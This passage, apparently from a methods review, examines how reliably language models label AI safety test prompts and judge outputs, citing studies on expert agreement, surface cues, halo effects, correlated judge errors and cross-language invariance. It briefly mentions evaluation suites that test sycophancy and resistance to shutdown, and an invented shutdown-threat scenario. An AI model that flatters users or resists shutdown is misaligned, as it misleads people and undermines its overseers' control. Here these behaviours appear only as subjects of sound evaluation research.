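| USB-based attack | 0.65 | 97.2% | 0% |

Hossain and colleagues say that models and humans agree on narrow technical categories but not on broad ones with unclear boundaries. Keylogging and social engineering fit this pattern well. A request to record keystrokes is easy to recognize, while many kinds of attack involve some manipulation of people.

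The other rows fit less well. Remote code execution is a technical term, yet the experts agreed with each other on only about a third of the prompts, and the models did worse. For USB-based attacks, the experts almost always agreed on a category, but it never matched the models' label. Agreement among the models didn't reveal this mismatch, since their kappa for USB-based attacks was about as high as for phishing, where their label matched the experts' every time the experts agreed.

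The total failure in the USB category may be due to prompts inheriting their labels from seeds. The counts in the dataset suggest that only about two seeds supplied the category. If the models voted for the wrong label on a seed, all 912 prompts made from it would carry that label. Some of the good results are also weaker evidence because they rest on so few seeds. The password-cracking category has a kappa of 0.80, but it contains exactly 912 prompts, the number one seed produces, and the kappa appears to reflect five of six models voting the same way on that seed.

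The kappas among the models also need caution because the researchers scored each vote by whether it matched the majority of those same votes. With this method, the kappa for all categories together was only 0.05, which Hossain and colleagues attribute partly to the method and partly to the number of categories.

Over the whole audit, the experts agreed on 72.6% of prompts. The models' label matched one expert's 54.2% of the time and the other's 64.8%. On the prompts where the experts agreed, however the models had voted, it matched theirs 71.1% of the time and so differed on more than a quarter. Hossain and colleagues nonetheless take the 71.1% figure as confirmation that unanimous models are a reliable stand-in for expert judgment. The averages also don't estimate agreement across the whole dataset, because the researchers deliberately took half of the sample from close votes. Larger models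 might agree with the experts more often than these six did.

### Do scenarios test the behavior they claim to test?

Testers can also show people an input with its label and ask whether the two fit. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, did this for 100 scenarios from a suite of 904, which covers 37 behaviors, including sycophancy and resistance to shutdown. They produced the suite with automated tools and by hand, and people reviewed all the machine-generated scenarios. They recruited 100 participants with AI experience as raters, with five for each scenario. One question was whether the scenario tests the behavior it is meant to test.

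The mean rating was 4.17 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.57. If that figure measures variation between scenarios, and the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, about one scenario in fifty would fall below the midpoint of the scale. This is encouraging evidence for assigned labels because the raters judged the finished scenarios and had no part in writing them.

Judging whether a given label fits is easier than choosing one, however. Someone who sees a scenario marked "sycophancy" only has to decide whether that description is reasonable, but might have picked "strategic deception" from a list of 37 behaviors if the scenario had come without a label. A scenario can also fit several behaviors equally well and would then get a high rating under any of them. A coverage claim that treats behaviors as separate levels needs raters to tell them apart, and blind labeling of the same 100 scenarios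 would test whether they can.

Petrova and Burden also compared a judge with human raters on 50 conversations produced by the systems they tested. The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human scores. The raters and the judge also ticked which listed faults they had seen in each conversation. The judge's F1 score against the human majority, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and wrongly reported items, was 0.11 for faults and 0.69 for good behaviors. This suggests that the judge often gave similar scores to the humans for different reasons. Labelers could also choose the same label as humans for different reasons. For example, a labeler could file a prompt under "authority manipulation" because of its formal tone, when a human would do so because the writer claims to be a court judge.

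### How agreement varies with the task

The largest body of evidence is about models used as judges. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks from 21 models by nine providers. On MT-Bench, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers or declare a tie, the judges agreed with humans 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. An agreement of 85% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

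Chance explains only part of the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48, although the researchers cite it as the reason. With three possible answers and a chance rate of one in three, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, and a kappa of 0.48 would correspond to about 65% agreement. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from comparisons that humans called a tie, which the 85% figure excludes and kappa apparently includes. Two statistics in the same row of a results table can describe different sets of items, which is another reason to publish the counts.

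On the other two benchmarks, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of almost 0.7. The best judges reached about 0.9 on both, but the weakest fell to 0.62 on RewardBench and 0.27 on JudgeBench, where judges must pick which of two answers is objectively correct. The judges' ranking also changed, with Llama 3.3 70B coming fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. If a model's rank as a judge changes this much between sets of questions, labeling risk categories well is weak evidence that the same model can label attack styles.

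Norman and colleagues also checked how consistently each judge repeated itself. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, had a repeat reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, the highest of any judge. But it chose the response in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, although every response appeared once in each position. The researchers had turned off or minimized the models' step-by-step reasoning, so these results may not carry over to models that reason before they answer. Testers could check a labeler for a similar bias by changing the order of the levels in the prompt.

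Two studies of text annotation come closer to what a labeler does, because the models read a text and decide which properties it has. They reach opposite conclusions. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures, asking them to identify 121 features, such as whether a ritual was a funeral or whether people danced in step. When the models were scored against a human expert's labels on 115 of these features, their average F1 ranged from 0.12 to 0.41. They did best on features that the texts state outright, such as a ritual's function, and worst on those a reader has to infer, such as psychological discomfort. Features with more than two options were much harder than yes-or-no features. Running a model ten times and taking its most common answer raised F1 by only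 0.01 or 0.02.

For most of these features, the human standard was one person's reading, so a disagreement could be the model's error or that person's. Two people independently coded the other six features, which concern people moving or singing together. The coders agreed on 89% of labels, but their average kappa was 0.57. The features were rare, and one coder missed on average about half of the cases the other marked. The models tended to make the opposite error, marking features that the coders had left out, and they agreed less with each other than the humans did, with an average kappa of 0.23. A labeler with this tendency would put mislabeled inputs in cells that should be empty.

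In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue for treating models as comparable to human coders. They took one concept, such as negative campaigning or moral rhetoric, from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen models and the three researchers then used the same written instructions to decide whether each text showed the concept. The researchers did not discuss the texts with each other.

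In the seven studies where humans agreed most, the average alpha between humans was 0.61. Between models and humans, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, excluding the oldest model, which did worse. In the other seven studies, the average was only 0.28 between humans and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between the same models and humans. In both groups, replacing a human coder with a recent model would have changed agreement little.

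The texts that were hard for humans to label were also hard for the models. The researchers compared the models with one human coder, separating texts on which the other two coders agreed from texts on which they split. In the first group of studies, the models matched that coder on 89% of texts where the other two agreed and 66% where they split. The 13 models also disagreed with each other about three times as much on texts the human coders disagreed on.

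These results set a modest standard for the models because the coders had no training on the tasks and did no trial round. A trained team would probably have agreed more. The researchers also wrote the instructions with the help of a language model, which may have favored the models, although a check on three studies with their original instructions gave similar results.

The conflict with the ethnographic study arises partly because the tasks differed in difficulty. Nakamura and colleagues asked one yes-or-no question per text and used several models from 2026. Goodall and colleagues used older models on long and sometimes obscure texts, and many features had several options. Labeling a prompt as "privacy" or not is closer to Nakamura's task, while choosing among ten overlapping attack styles is closer to Goodall's.

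### What does human disagreement imply?

In both text studies, models did worse on features or concepts that humans found hard to agree on. Among the six ritual features with two coders, the correlation between human kappa and the models' F1 was 0.61. Goodall and colleagues describe human agreement as an approximate ceiling on model performance.

A model can agree with a person more often than two people agree with each other, without any fault in the comparison. Suppose two people each misread 10% of inputs on a yes-or-no question, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A labeler that made no mistakes would agree with either of them 90% of the time. On the hardest concepts in the political science studies, most models exceeded the agreement between humans. But a model's agreement with one person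 can't exceed that person's own accuracy, so testers who want to detect a very good labeler need the combined labels of several people.

A low ceiling can have different causes, and each calls for a different response. The definition may be poor: if the instructions for "emotional manipulation" don't mention flattery, some coders will count it and others won't. The simplest check is to rewrite the definition and have people label again. Nakamura and colleagues did this for whether a text concerns an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. Alpha among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models rose to between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models did worse, perhaps because they had trouble following the longer instructions.

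People may also disagree about the concept itself. Two experts can fully understand a definition and still reach different conclusions about whether honest but relentless persuasion is manipulative. The same people will then take the same sides across inputs, and clearer wording will make the dispute easier to see but won't resolve it. Testers can choose one reading and name it in the report, or publish coverage under both.

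Sometimes the input itself is ambiguous. A request for help getting into a husband's phone could come from an abuser, a worried spouse or someone whose husband has forgotten his passcode. The same person may label such a request differently on different days. A rule such as "when in doubt, answer no" would raise agreement on these inputs without making them clearer, so higher agreement after a change of rules doesn't always mean better labels.

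When some texts remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range, from the share if none of them has the property to the share if all of them do. If 60 of 1,000 inputs clearly concern privacy and another 40 arguably do, the share is between 6% and 10%. The same method works for coverage. If clear cases fill 80 of 100 cells and another 10 contain only ambiguous inputs, coverage is between 80% and 90%.

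To find ambiguous inputs without having people label everything, testers can have several models label every input and send people only those on which the models disagree. This catches many of the texts that divide humans, but it would miss cases like the USB prompts, where most of the models agreed on a label that both experts rejected. The only way to detect such cases is to have people also label a random sample of the inputs on which the models agree.

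### Can a model replace one human annotator?

Developers often need to decide whether a model may take over the labeling, and no particular value of kappa settles this. In 2025, Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed a direct method, the alternative annotator test. It checks whether the model represents a group of human annotators about as well as a member of the group does. The test requires at least three people to label the same sample.

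The test sets one person aside and looks at each input in turn. It checks whether the model's label or the absent person's label is closer to the labels of the remaining people. If both are equally close, both get credit. Call the share of inputs on which the model gets credit ρ<sub>model</sub>, and the corresponding share for the person ρ<sub>human</sub>. The model beats that person if the data show, beyond chance, that

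$$\rho_{model} > \rho_{human} - \varepsilon$$

The margin ε reflects how much cheaper and faster the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the alternative is an expert and 0.1 when it is a crowd worker. The procedure is repeated for each person in the group, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose that on 100 inputs, the model and the absent person are equally close to the others 80 times, the model is closer 8 times, and the person is closer 12 times. The model then gets credit on 88% of inputs and the person on 92%. The model passes with a margin of 0.2, since its four-point deficit is well within the limit, but fails with a margin of 0.1 because the sample is too small to rule out a deficit of more than ten points. A report should state the margin, since the result depends on it and the developer chooses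 it based on costs.

Passing also means less when the human annotators disagree a lot, because the model then only has to match an unreliable human annotator. Passing would show that the model labels inputs as people do, which is weaker than showing that the labels capture the construct.

Rare levels are a problem for this test too. If 5% of inputs have a property and people agree on the rest, a model that never marks the property can be further from the group than the absent person on only about 5% of inputs. That is within either margin, so the model could pass the test on a sample of 100 without ever recognizing the property. Testers can avoid this by running the test separately for each level, on a sample with enough inputs that people, and not only the labeler, have assigned to that level.

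## Can a labeler agree with humans and still measure the wrong thing?

A labeler can match human labels on nearly every input in a sample without responding to the construct. Suppose half of the scenarios in a suite put strong pressure on the system, and 95% of those mention a deadline, compared with 5% of the low-pressure scenarios. A program that searches for deadline words would agree with careful human readers on 95% of the suite, with a kappa of 0.90. If the next suite creates pressure through threats and pleading instead, the program will label nearly all of its scenarios low-pressure.

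*Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed research that uses models for measurement and found that the most common validity check was agreement with a trusted set of labels. This check can mislead when the labeler relies on surface cues, when it scores several axes from one overall impression, or when the trusted labels come from models that make the same mistakes.

### Labels that follow surface cues

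Assigned labels are especially likely to come with surface cues, because a generator that receives the same instruction many times tends to repeat itself. If it begins every "emotional manipulation" prompt with a plea for help, a labeler can identify those prompts from the plea alone.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines a benchmark for judges that read the log of an AI agent's run and name the step that went wrong. The benchmark's developers had inserted the errors themselves, so the correct answer was a kind of assigned label. In all but one of a group of 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. Using only this cue, a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, was right 58.8% of the time.

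The existence of a cue doesn't prove that a judge uses it. To test this, Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, which moved the cue but left the error in place. Judges they had fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7% before the change and lost between 31 and 99 points after it. Judges without this training lost at most 9 points. By analogy, a labeler trained on assigned labels needs this check more urgently than a general-purpose model that works from a written definition.

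### Edits that should and shouldn't change the label

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose a more general test with two conditions. A judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit preserves the construct, and it should change when a small edit changes the construct. They call the two rates invariance (*S*) and construct sensitivity (*R*):

$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{edit preserves the construct})$$

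$$R = P(\text{different verdict} \mid \text{edit changes the construct})$$

*R* is different from the sensitivity in the Rogan-Gladen formula. Testers need both *S* and *R*. A judge that always returns the same verdict has an *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has an *S* of 0 and an *R* of 1. Neither judge is useful, but averaging the two rates would give each a score of 0.5.

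The construct in their experiment was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The researchers used seven types of edits to make claims go further. Some widened a claim's scope, for example by changing "some" to "all". Others made a claim stronger without extending it to more cases, for example by deleting "may". Five types of control edits were meant to change only the form, such as the word order or formatting. Models from separate families wrote the edits, checked them and judged the results.

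People decided which edits changed the meaning, because otherwise the experiment would only have compared models with other models. Three annotators each labeled all 478 sentence pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited, and on average two annotators agreed on about 85% of pairs. A majority confirmed 246 of the 288 edits that were supposed to change the claim, but the researchers could use only 96 of the 190 controls. They dropped two types of control that lengthened the sentence, because the annotators disagreed about them too often. In an early batch, padding such as "as is well known" had accidentally made claims stronger. After the researchers fixed this, one annotator still thought that describing a thing more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it.

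Seven judges, all lighter models rather than their makers' strongest, graded claims across four domains. The researchers converted the grades into verdicts using a threshold that kept each judge's invariance at 0.90 or higher. Invariance averaged 0.945, but construct sensitivity averaged 0.319, meaning the judges missed about two thirds of the changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, detecting 56%, while Llama 4 Scout detected 9%. All seven detected wider scope more often than greater strength, with averages of 38% and 26%. Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict 21% of the time.

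These judges may still get most ordinary claims right. The edits were small by design, and a small edit can shift a judge's assessment without changing its verdict. Stronger models may also do better. The abstract also reports that a demand for accuracy affects scope and strength in opposite directions, but the body of the paper lists that experiment as not yet done.

The same test would work for a labeler of inputs. The edits below are invented examples for an axis called "pressure on the system". In the scenario, an AI agent is preparing a report with a missing figure, and its manager sends a message.

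| Version (invented) | Manager's message | True level |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "The board meets on Friday. If the figure isn't ready, leave the field blank." | Mild |
| Edit that preserves pressure | "The board is meeting on Friday. Leave the field blank if the figure isn't ready." | Mild |
| Edit that raises pressure | "The board meets on Friday. If the figure isn't ready, we'll shut you down." | Extreme |

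A labeler that looks for deadlines would call all three versions "mild", which is right for the reworded message and wrong for the threat. Testers would need many such sets to estimate the two rates, and people would have to confirm that each edit does what its writer intended. The test matters for coverage because suites often grow by rewriting existing prompts, and a labeler that misses small changes could put the new prompts in the same cells as the originals.

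### How much can surface form predict?

Chen and colleagues also examined the datasets that researchers use to validate judges. They trained simple programs to predict the labels from surface form alone, such as length, punctuation, formatting and short strings of characters. Given two responses, the programs picked the one labeled as preferred 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper gives this range for five public datasets, but it comes from only four, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single responses and no result for pairs.

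The highest figure, 67.4%, was for human votes on MT-Bench. Surface form can't account for all the agreement that Norman and colleagues found there, since their judges matched human votes 79% to 85% of the time. It could account for about half of the gap between chance and those figures, although a judge may also get the same pairs right for good reasons. RewardBench's developers tried to control for length, yet the rule "prefer the shorter response" was still right on 59.7% of its pairs.

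The result was far more extreme for a dataset whose labels came from how each text was generated, where a program that saw only surface form was right on 99.6% of pairs. A labeler could agree with such labels almost perfectly without measuring the construct. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far human agreement exceeds the score of the best surface-only program. If people match the labels 95% of the time and a program that counts words matches them 93% of the time, the dataset can hardly distinguish a good labeler from one that only counts words.

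Developers can run this check on their own assigned labels, and they can sometimes remove the cue through test design. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that judges' scores correlated with response length at 0.21 to 0.25 on public benchmarks, but at almost exactly zero on prompts that set explicit limits on format and length.

### Separate axes, one impression

A labeler can also respond to something real but let one overall impression make its ratings on separate axes more alike, which psychologists call halo. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) defines halo for essay graders as correlation among a rater's sub-scores beyond what the writers' real abilities explain. A labeler with halo might find a prompt about nerve gas alarming and rate it high on harm, pressure and deception, even if the writer asks politely and openly.

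Checking each axis against human labels may not reveal that a labeler is measuring the wrong thing. Such a check provides evidence of convergent validity, meaning that different measures of the same property agree. Testers also need evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different properties are as distinct as the properties themselves. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) points out that early studies of model judges relied mainly on convergent validity, while other research found that models often confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance.

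In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table that shows both kinds of evidence. It requires at least two properties ("traits") and at least two ways of measuring each ("methods"). In the invented example below, a person and a model each rate the same prompts from 1 to 5 for pressure and for seriousness of harm. The entries are correlations, and those in brackets show how well each measure agrees with itself when repeated.

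| | Human: pressure | Human: harm | Model: pressure | Model: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: pressure | (0.85) | | | |
| Human: harm | 0.20 | (0.85) | | |
| Model: pressure | **0.60** | 0.50 | (0.95) | |
| Model: harm | 0.45 | **0.65** | 0.90 | (0.95) |

The numbers in bold compare the person and the model on the same property. If the developers published only these, readers would conclude that both axes work fairly well. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the matrix to ergonomic assessments, restates Campbell and Fiske's criteria for reading the rest. The repeat correlations should be the highest in the table, but the person's (0.85) are lower than the correlation between the model's pressure and harm ratings (0.90). The bold numbers should exceed the correlations between one rater's pressure ratings and the other's harm ratings,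 and they do, though not by much. They should also exceed the correlations between different properties rated by the same rater. The model fails this criterion badly, because its pressure ratings correlate at 0.90 with its own harm ratings and at only 0.60 with the person's pressure ratings. The person's pressure and harm ratings correlate at only 0.20.

The matrix is informative only if the methods really differ. Two prompts to the same model would share most of that model's tendencies, so their agreement would be weak evidence of convergent validity. Correlations also require ordered levels, so testers would need another measure of association for unordered axes such as attack style.

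Real judge models have produced correlations as high as the 0.90 in the invented example. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judge models compare responses to difficult user questions from a benchmark called Arena-Hard Auto. The judges rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and also gave an overall verdict. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93, so the five ratings carried little more information than one. The overall verdicts also did not follow closely from the ratings, which left 26% of the variation in one judge's verdicts unexplained and about 90% in another's.

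A better response may really be more correct, more complete and better written, so high correlation doesn't prove a halo effect. Human ratings on the same criteria would show how much of the correlation is real, as the person's ratings do in the matrix above. The evidence also covers only judge models from 2025 or earlier. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that GPT-4o's ratings of correctness, completeness and style merged into one "quality" factor, while safety and conciseness stayed mostly separate.

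The evidence is mixed on whether asking about one criterion at a time helps. In Sunkavalli's test of essay graders, separate calls halved the halo effect. Feuer and colleagues found that asking separately changed the scores a lot but not the ranking of the tested models, and they concluded that joint scoring was not causing the problem.

### What collapse does to a grid

Suppose 500 inputs fill a grid of five pressure levels by five harm levels, with 20 inputs truly in each cell. A labeler gets pressure right every time. For 93% of inputs, it copies the pressure level onto the harm axis, and for the other 7% it labels harm correctly. Its labels on the two axes then correlate at 0.93.

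Every cell truly contains 20 inputs, but the labeler puts about 94 in each of the five diagonal cells, where the two levels match, and an average of 1.4 in each of the other 20 cells. About five of those 20 look empty. Reported coverage is 81% if one input is enough to fill a cell and about 21% if a cell needs five. The missing combinations include mild pressure with grave harm, such as a polite request for help with a bioweapon.

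The inputs off the diagonal may be there because of labeling errors. If the labeler guessed the harm level at random for that 7% of inputs, the counts would look the same, but four out of five inputs in those cells would have the wrong harm label.

The same pattern could also accurately describe the suite. A generator may write its most dangerous requests in its most urgent tone, which would leave the off-diagonal cells truly empty. People can settle this by labeling a random sample on both axes. If their labels also fall mostly on the diagonal, the suite needs requests that fill the missing combinations. Otherwise, the labeler needs fixing.

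### When several models make the same mistake

Because human labels are expensive, developers often have a panel of models vote on each input. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), for instance, provides 1,554 test prompts labeled by consensus among models. Agreement among the models is strong evidence that a label is correct only if their errors are independent.

Suppose two labelers each choose the wrong level for 10% of inputs on a ten-level axis. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong levels, they will agree on the same wrong level for about one input in 900. Keeping only the inputs on which they agree would then remove nearly all the mislabeled inputs that inflate coverage. But if the second labeler repeats half of the first one's errors, they will agree on a wrong label for at least 5% of inputs, or at least 50 in a suite of 1,000,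 instead of about one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap on a task close to labeling. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The standard was the majority vote of 100 people per pair. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

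$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such pair. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that Kohli calculated for independent voters of the same accuracy. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so a panel may do better on clearer inputs.

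Choosing models from different families helps in some cases. Anand had five open-weight judges score the same responses and found that they disagreed 2.17 times as much across families as within them, after allowing for differences in how they used the scale. Using the same model through two providers added almost no variety. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 21 model configurations that checked labels on products sold online. The configurations' errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The full panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, though it outperformed each of its members.

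A panel of similar models is therefore weak evidence, but using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges that choose the better of two responses. Errors by leading models from different providers correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, making the three judges equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Some of this correlation could come from mistakes in the reference answers, since each mistake would count as an error for every judge that was right.

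The errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Independent judges help reveal doubtful labels, but adding them doesn't always make a panel more accurate.

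In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), three models labeled passages of privacy policies and agreed with a kappa of 0.858. The paper rightly attributes this agreement to clear instructions and an easy task rather than to expert judgment, and it also checks the method against human annotations.

### Human labels share biases too

A defender of model labels could reply, with good evidence, that people also rely on surface cues, confuse axes and repeat each other's mistakes. Sunkavalli found no credible sign that model graders show a stronger halo effect than trained human graders. Among the MT-Bench labels, surface form predicted human votes best, and Chen and colleagues could not rule out that the voters simply preferred longer answers. Chehbouni and colleagues add that studies often give annotators vague criteria, so the resulting labels may not capture the intended property.

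In Kohli's data, human annotators on three datasets were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. The annotators were therefore less independent than their number suggests, but more independent than the models. However, the majority of annotators also defined the right answer, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct, and the comparison can't detect the biases that people share most widely.

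People can mislabel features too, so their labels shouldn't be treated as the truth, and a labeler's agreement with them is weaker evidence that it measures the right thing. If people and models both mistake formal language for authority, they will agree on the wrong label, and a larger sample will only confirm that they agree. Comparing a test with an edited version of it avoids part of this problem. People still have to judge the edits, but they only need to say which version puts more pressure on the system. They can agree on that even if they disagree about whether the pressure in either version counts as "moderate".

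## Does a label mean the same across languages, topics and labelers?

When one labeler sorts one kind of input, it matters little where "mild" pressure ends and "moderate" pressure begins, because the same boundary applies to every input. The boundary matters more when developers report that the Hindi half of a suite covers as much as the English half, or that a new suite covers more than an old one labeled by a different model. Such comparisons hold only if the labels mean the same thing in both sets of inputs.

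Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement invariance, factor analysis and factorial invariance*, defined it formally. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, restate the definition as

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\ g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here *X* is the observed score, ξ is the true level of the property being measured, *g* is the group and *F* is the distribution of scores. For a labeler, the equation means that inputs with the same true level get the same distribution of labels in every group. For example, if we already know how much pressure a scenario contains, knowing that it is in Hindi should not help us predict its label.

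Groups can differ in their true levels even when a labeler is invariant. If the Hindi scenarios are gentler, fewer of them should get the label "high". An invariant labeler can also make mistakes, as long as it makes them at the same rate in every group. For a yes-or-no label, this means the same sensitivity and specificity in every group. Error rates from English inputs can therefore correct a Hindi total only if invariance holds.

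Sühr and colleagues point out that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups. Both could happen with a label for pressure. A labeler may read Hindi less well than English. But in a language with elaborate polite forms, dropping them might itself be a threat, and a definition written for English wouldn't mention it.

### Equal suites, unequal coverage

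Suppose the true pressure of the inputs follows the same normal distribution in two languages, and the labeler ranks the inputs perfectly in both. It labels pressure "high" from 1.0 standard deviation above the mean in language A, but only from 1.5 in language B. Each language's test suite has 200 inputs, 20 in each of ten risk categories, and the developers count the categories that contain high-pressure inputs.

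| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for "high" | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Share of inputs labeled "high" | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| Categories covered, at least one input needed | 9.7 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| Categories covered, at least three inputs needed | 6.4 of 10 | 1.5 of 10 |

The last two rows are averages over many such suites. The inputs are identical across the columns. Raising the minimum protects against stray labels but makes this distortion worse.

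Checks within each language could easily miss the problem. The labeler ranks inputs perfectly in both languages, so its correlation with true pressure looks equally good. If people put the boundary at 1.0 in both languages, they would agree with the labeler on 91% of inputs in language B.

### Which comparisons are safe?

Testers can't observe true pressure, so they can't check the definition directly. They can collect several signs of pressure and model how each one depends on it. For example, a labeler could rate every scenario from 1 to 5 for the seriousness of any threat, the tightness of the deadline and the insistence of the demand. In the linear factor model, each rating is

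$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

The intercept α<sub>i</sub> is the expected rating when pressure is zero. The loading λ<sub>i</sub> is how much the rating rises with each unit of pressure, and ε<sub>i</sub> is everything else that affects the rating. Researchers fit the model in each group and test whether the groups can share the same values, adding one requirement at a time.

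| Step | What must match between groups | What testers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which ratings reflect which property | Only the structure of the axes |
| Metric, or weak | Also the loadings | Differences within each group, and how steeply failures rise with pressure |
| Scalar, or strong | Also the intercepts | Average levels of pressure |
| Strict | Also the variance of ε | The spread of ratings, and so the share above a cutoff |

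Suppose the deadline rating follows 1 + 0.8ξ in English and 1.5 + 0.8ξ in Hindi, where ξ is the amount of pressure in the scenario. One more unit of pressure adds 0.8 points in both languages, so metric invariance holds for this rating. But the Hindi average will be half a point higher than the English average when the pressure is the same. If the Hindi loading were 0.4, differences between scenarios would not be comparable either, because the same step from mild to extreme pressure would change the Hindi rating by half as much as the English one.

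Coverage claims require more than scalar invariance because they count the inputs on each side of a boundary. Suppose true pressure has a standard deviation of 1 and the boundary lies 1.5 above the mean. A labeler whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 will label 9% of inputs "high". If its errors are twice as large in another language, it will label 14% "high" there, although the average rating is the same. Hiring and admissions tests also depend on who falls above a cutoff, and Meredith argued that fairness in those tests requires strict invariance.

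The linear model suits ratings on a scale. For yes-or-no labels, researchers can use item response theory, which models the probability of each answer. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, used both approaches to test whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China were comparable. Wu, Li and Zumbo warn that comparability "should never be naively assumed", even for the same respondents at different times. For labelers, that would include successive versions of one model.

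Sometimes a single question makes a label mean different things in different groups. A question shows differential item functioning if inputs with the same underlying level of the feature get different answers to it depending on their group. To find such questions, testers match inputs on their answers to the other questions and compare the groups within each matched set. If a labeler found a threat in 60% of English scenarios but 35% of Hindi scenarios with the same answers to the other questions, testers could rewrite or drop the threat question and keep the rest.

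However, matching can miss a bias that affects every question. If a labeler is stricter on every question in Hindi, the Hindi scenarios matched to English ones will actually contain more pressure, and no single question will stand out. Comparing translations of the same inputs avoids this problem, because both versions should have the same true level of pressure however the labeler scores them.

### The same requests under different labelers

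In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) used translations to study both labeling and judging. They took 89 requests from a safety benchmark. Fifty asked for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields, such as whether someone qualifies for a credit card. The other 39 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics. By changing names, places and currencies, the researchers expanded the first group to 300 requests and the second to 56. They then used Google Translate to translate the requests into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

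Six general-purpose models labeled each request as benign, dual-use or malicious. This is direct evidence about labelers, since the models saw only the request. Their labels for the 300 English requests for decisions or advice differed enormously:

| Labeler | Benign | Dual-use | Malicious (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 16.2% | 2.9% |
| Command A | 75.3% | 23.7% | 1.0% |
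| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.2% | 13.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.9% | 29.4% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.5% | 25.1% | 29.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.7% | 58.8% | 28.5% |

Assuming every request received a label, Command A labeled about three of the same 300 requests malicious, while Gemini labeled 88 malicious. A developer who needed malicious requests in each of ten categories could report success or failure depending on which model labeled them. The researchers collected no human labels, so nobody can tell from these data which model is most accurate. The models differed much less on the violent requests, and no model labeled more than about 7% of those benign.

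Language made less difference than the choice of model. Across the six languages, the share of decision and advice requests that each general-purpose model labeled benign varied by 6 to 14 points, while in English it varied by 68 points between models. Llama Guard, the specialized safety classifier, was far less consistent across languages than the general-purpose models. It labeled 64% of these requests safe in English and 71% in French, but only 30% in Hindi and 32% in Telugu. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe the results in other languages as similar to those in English, which fits the general-purpose models much better than Llama Guard.

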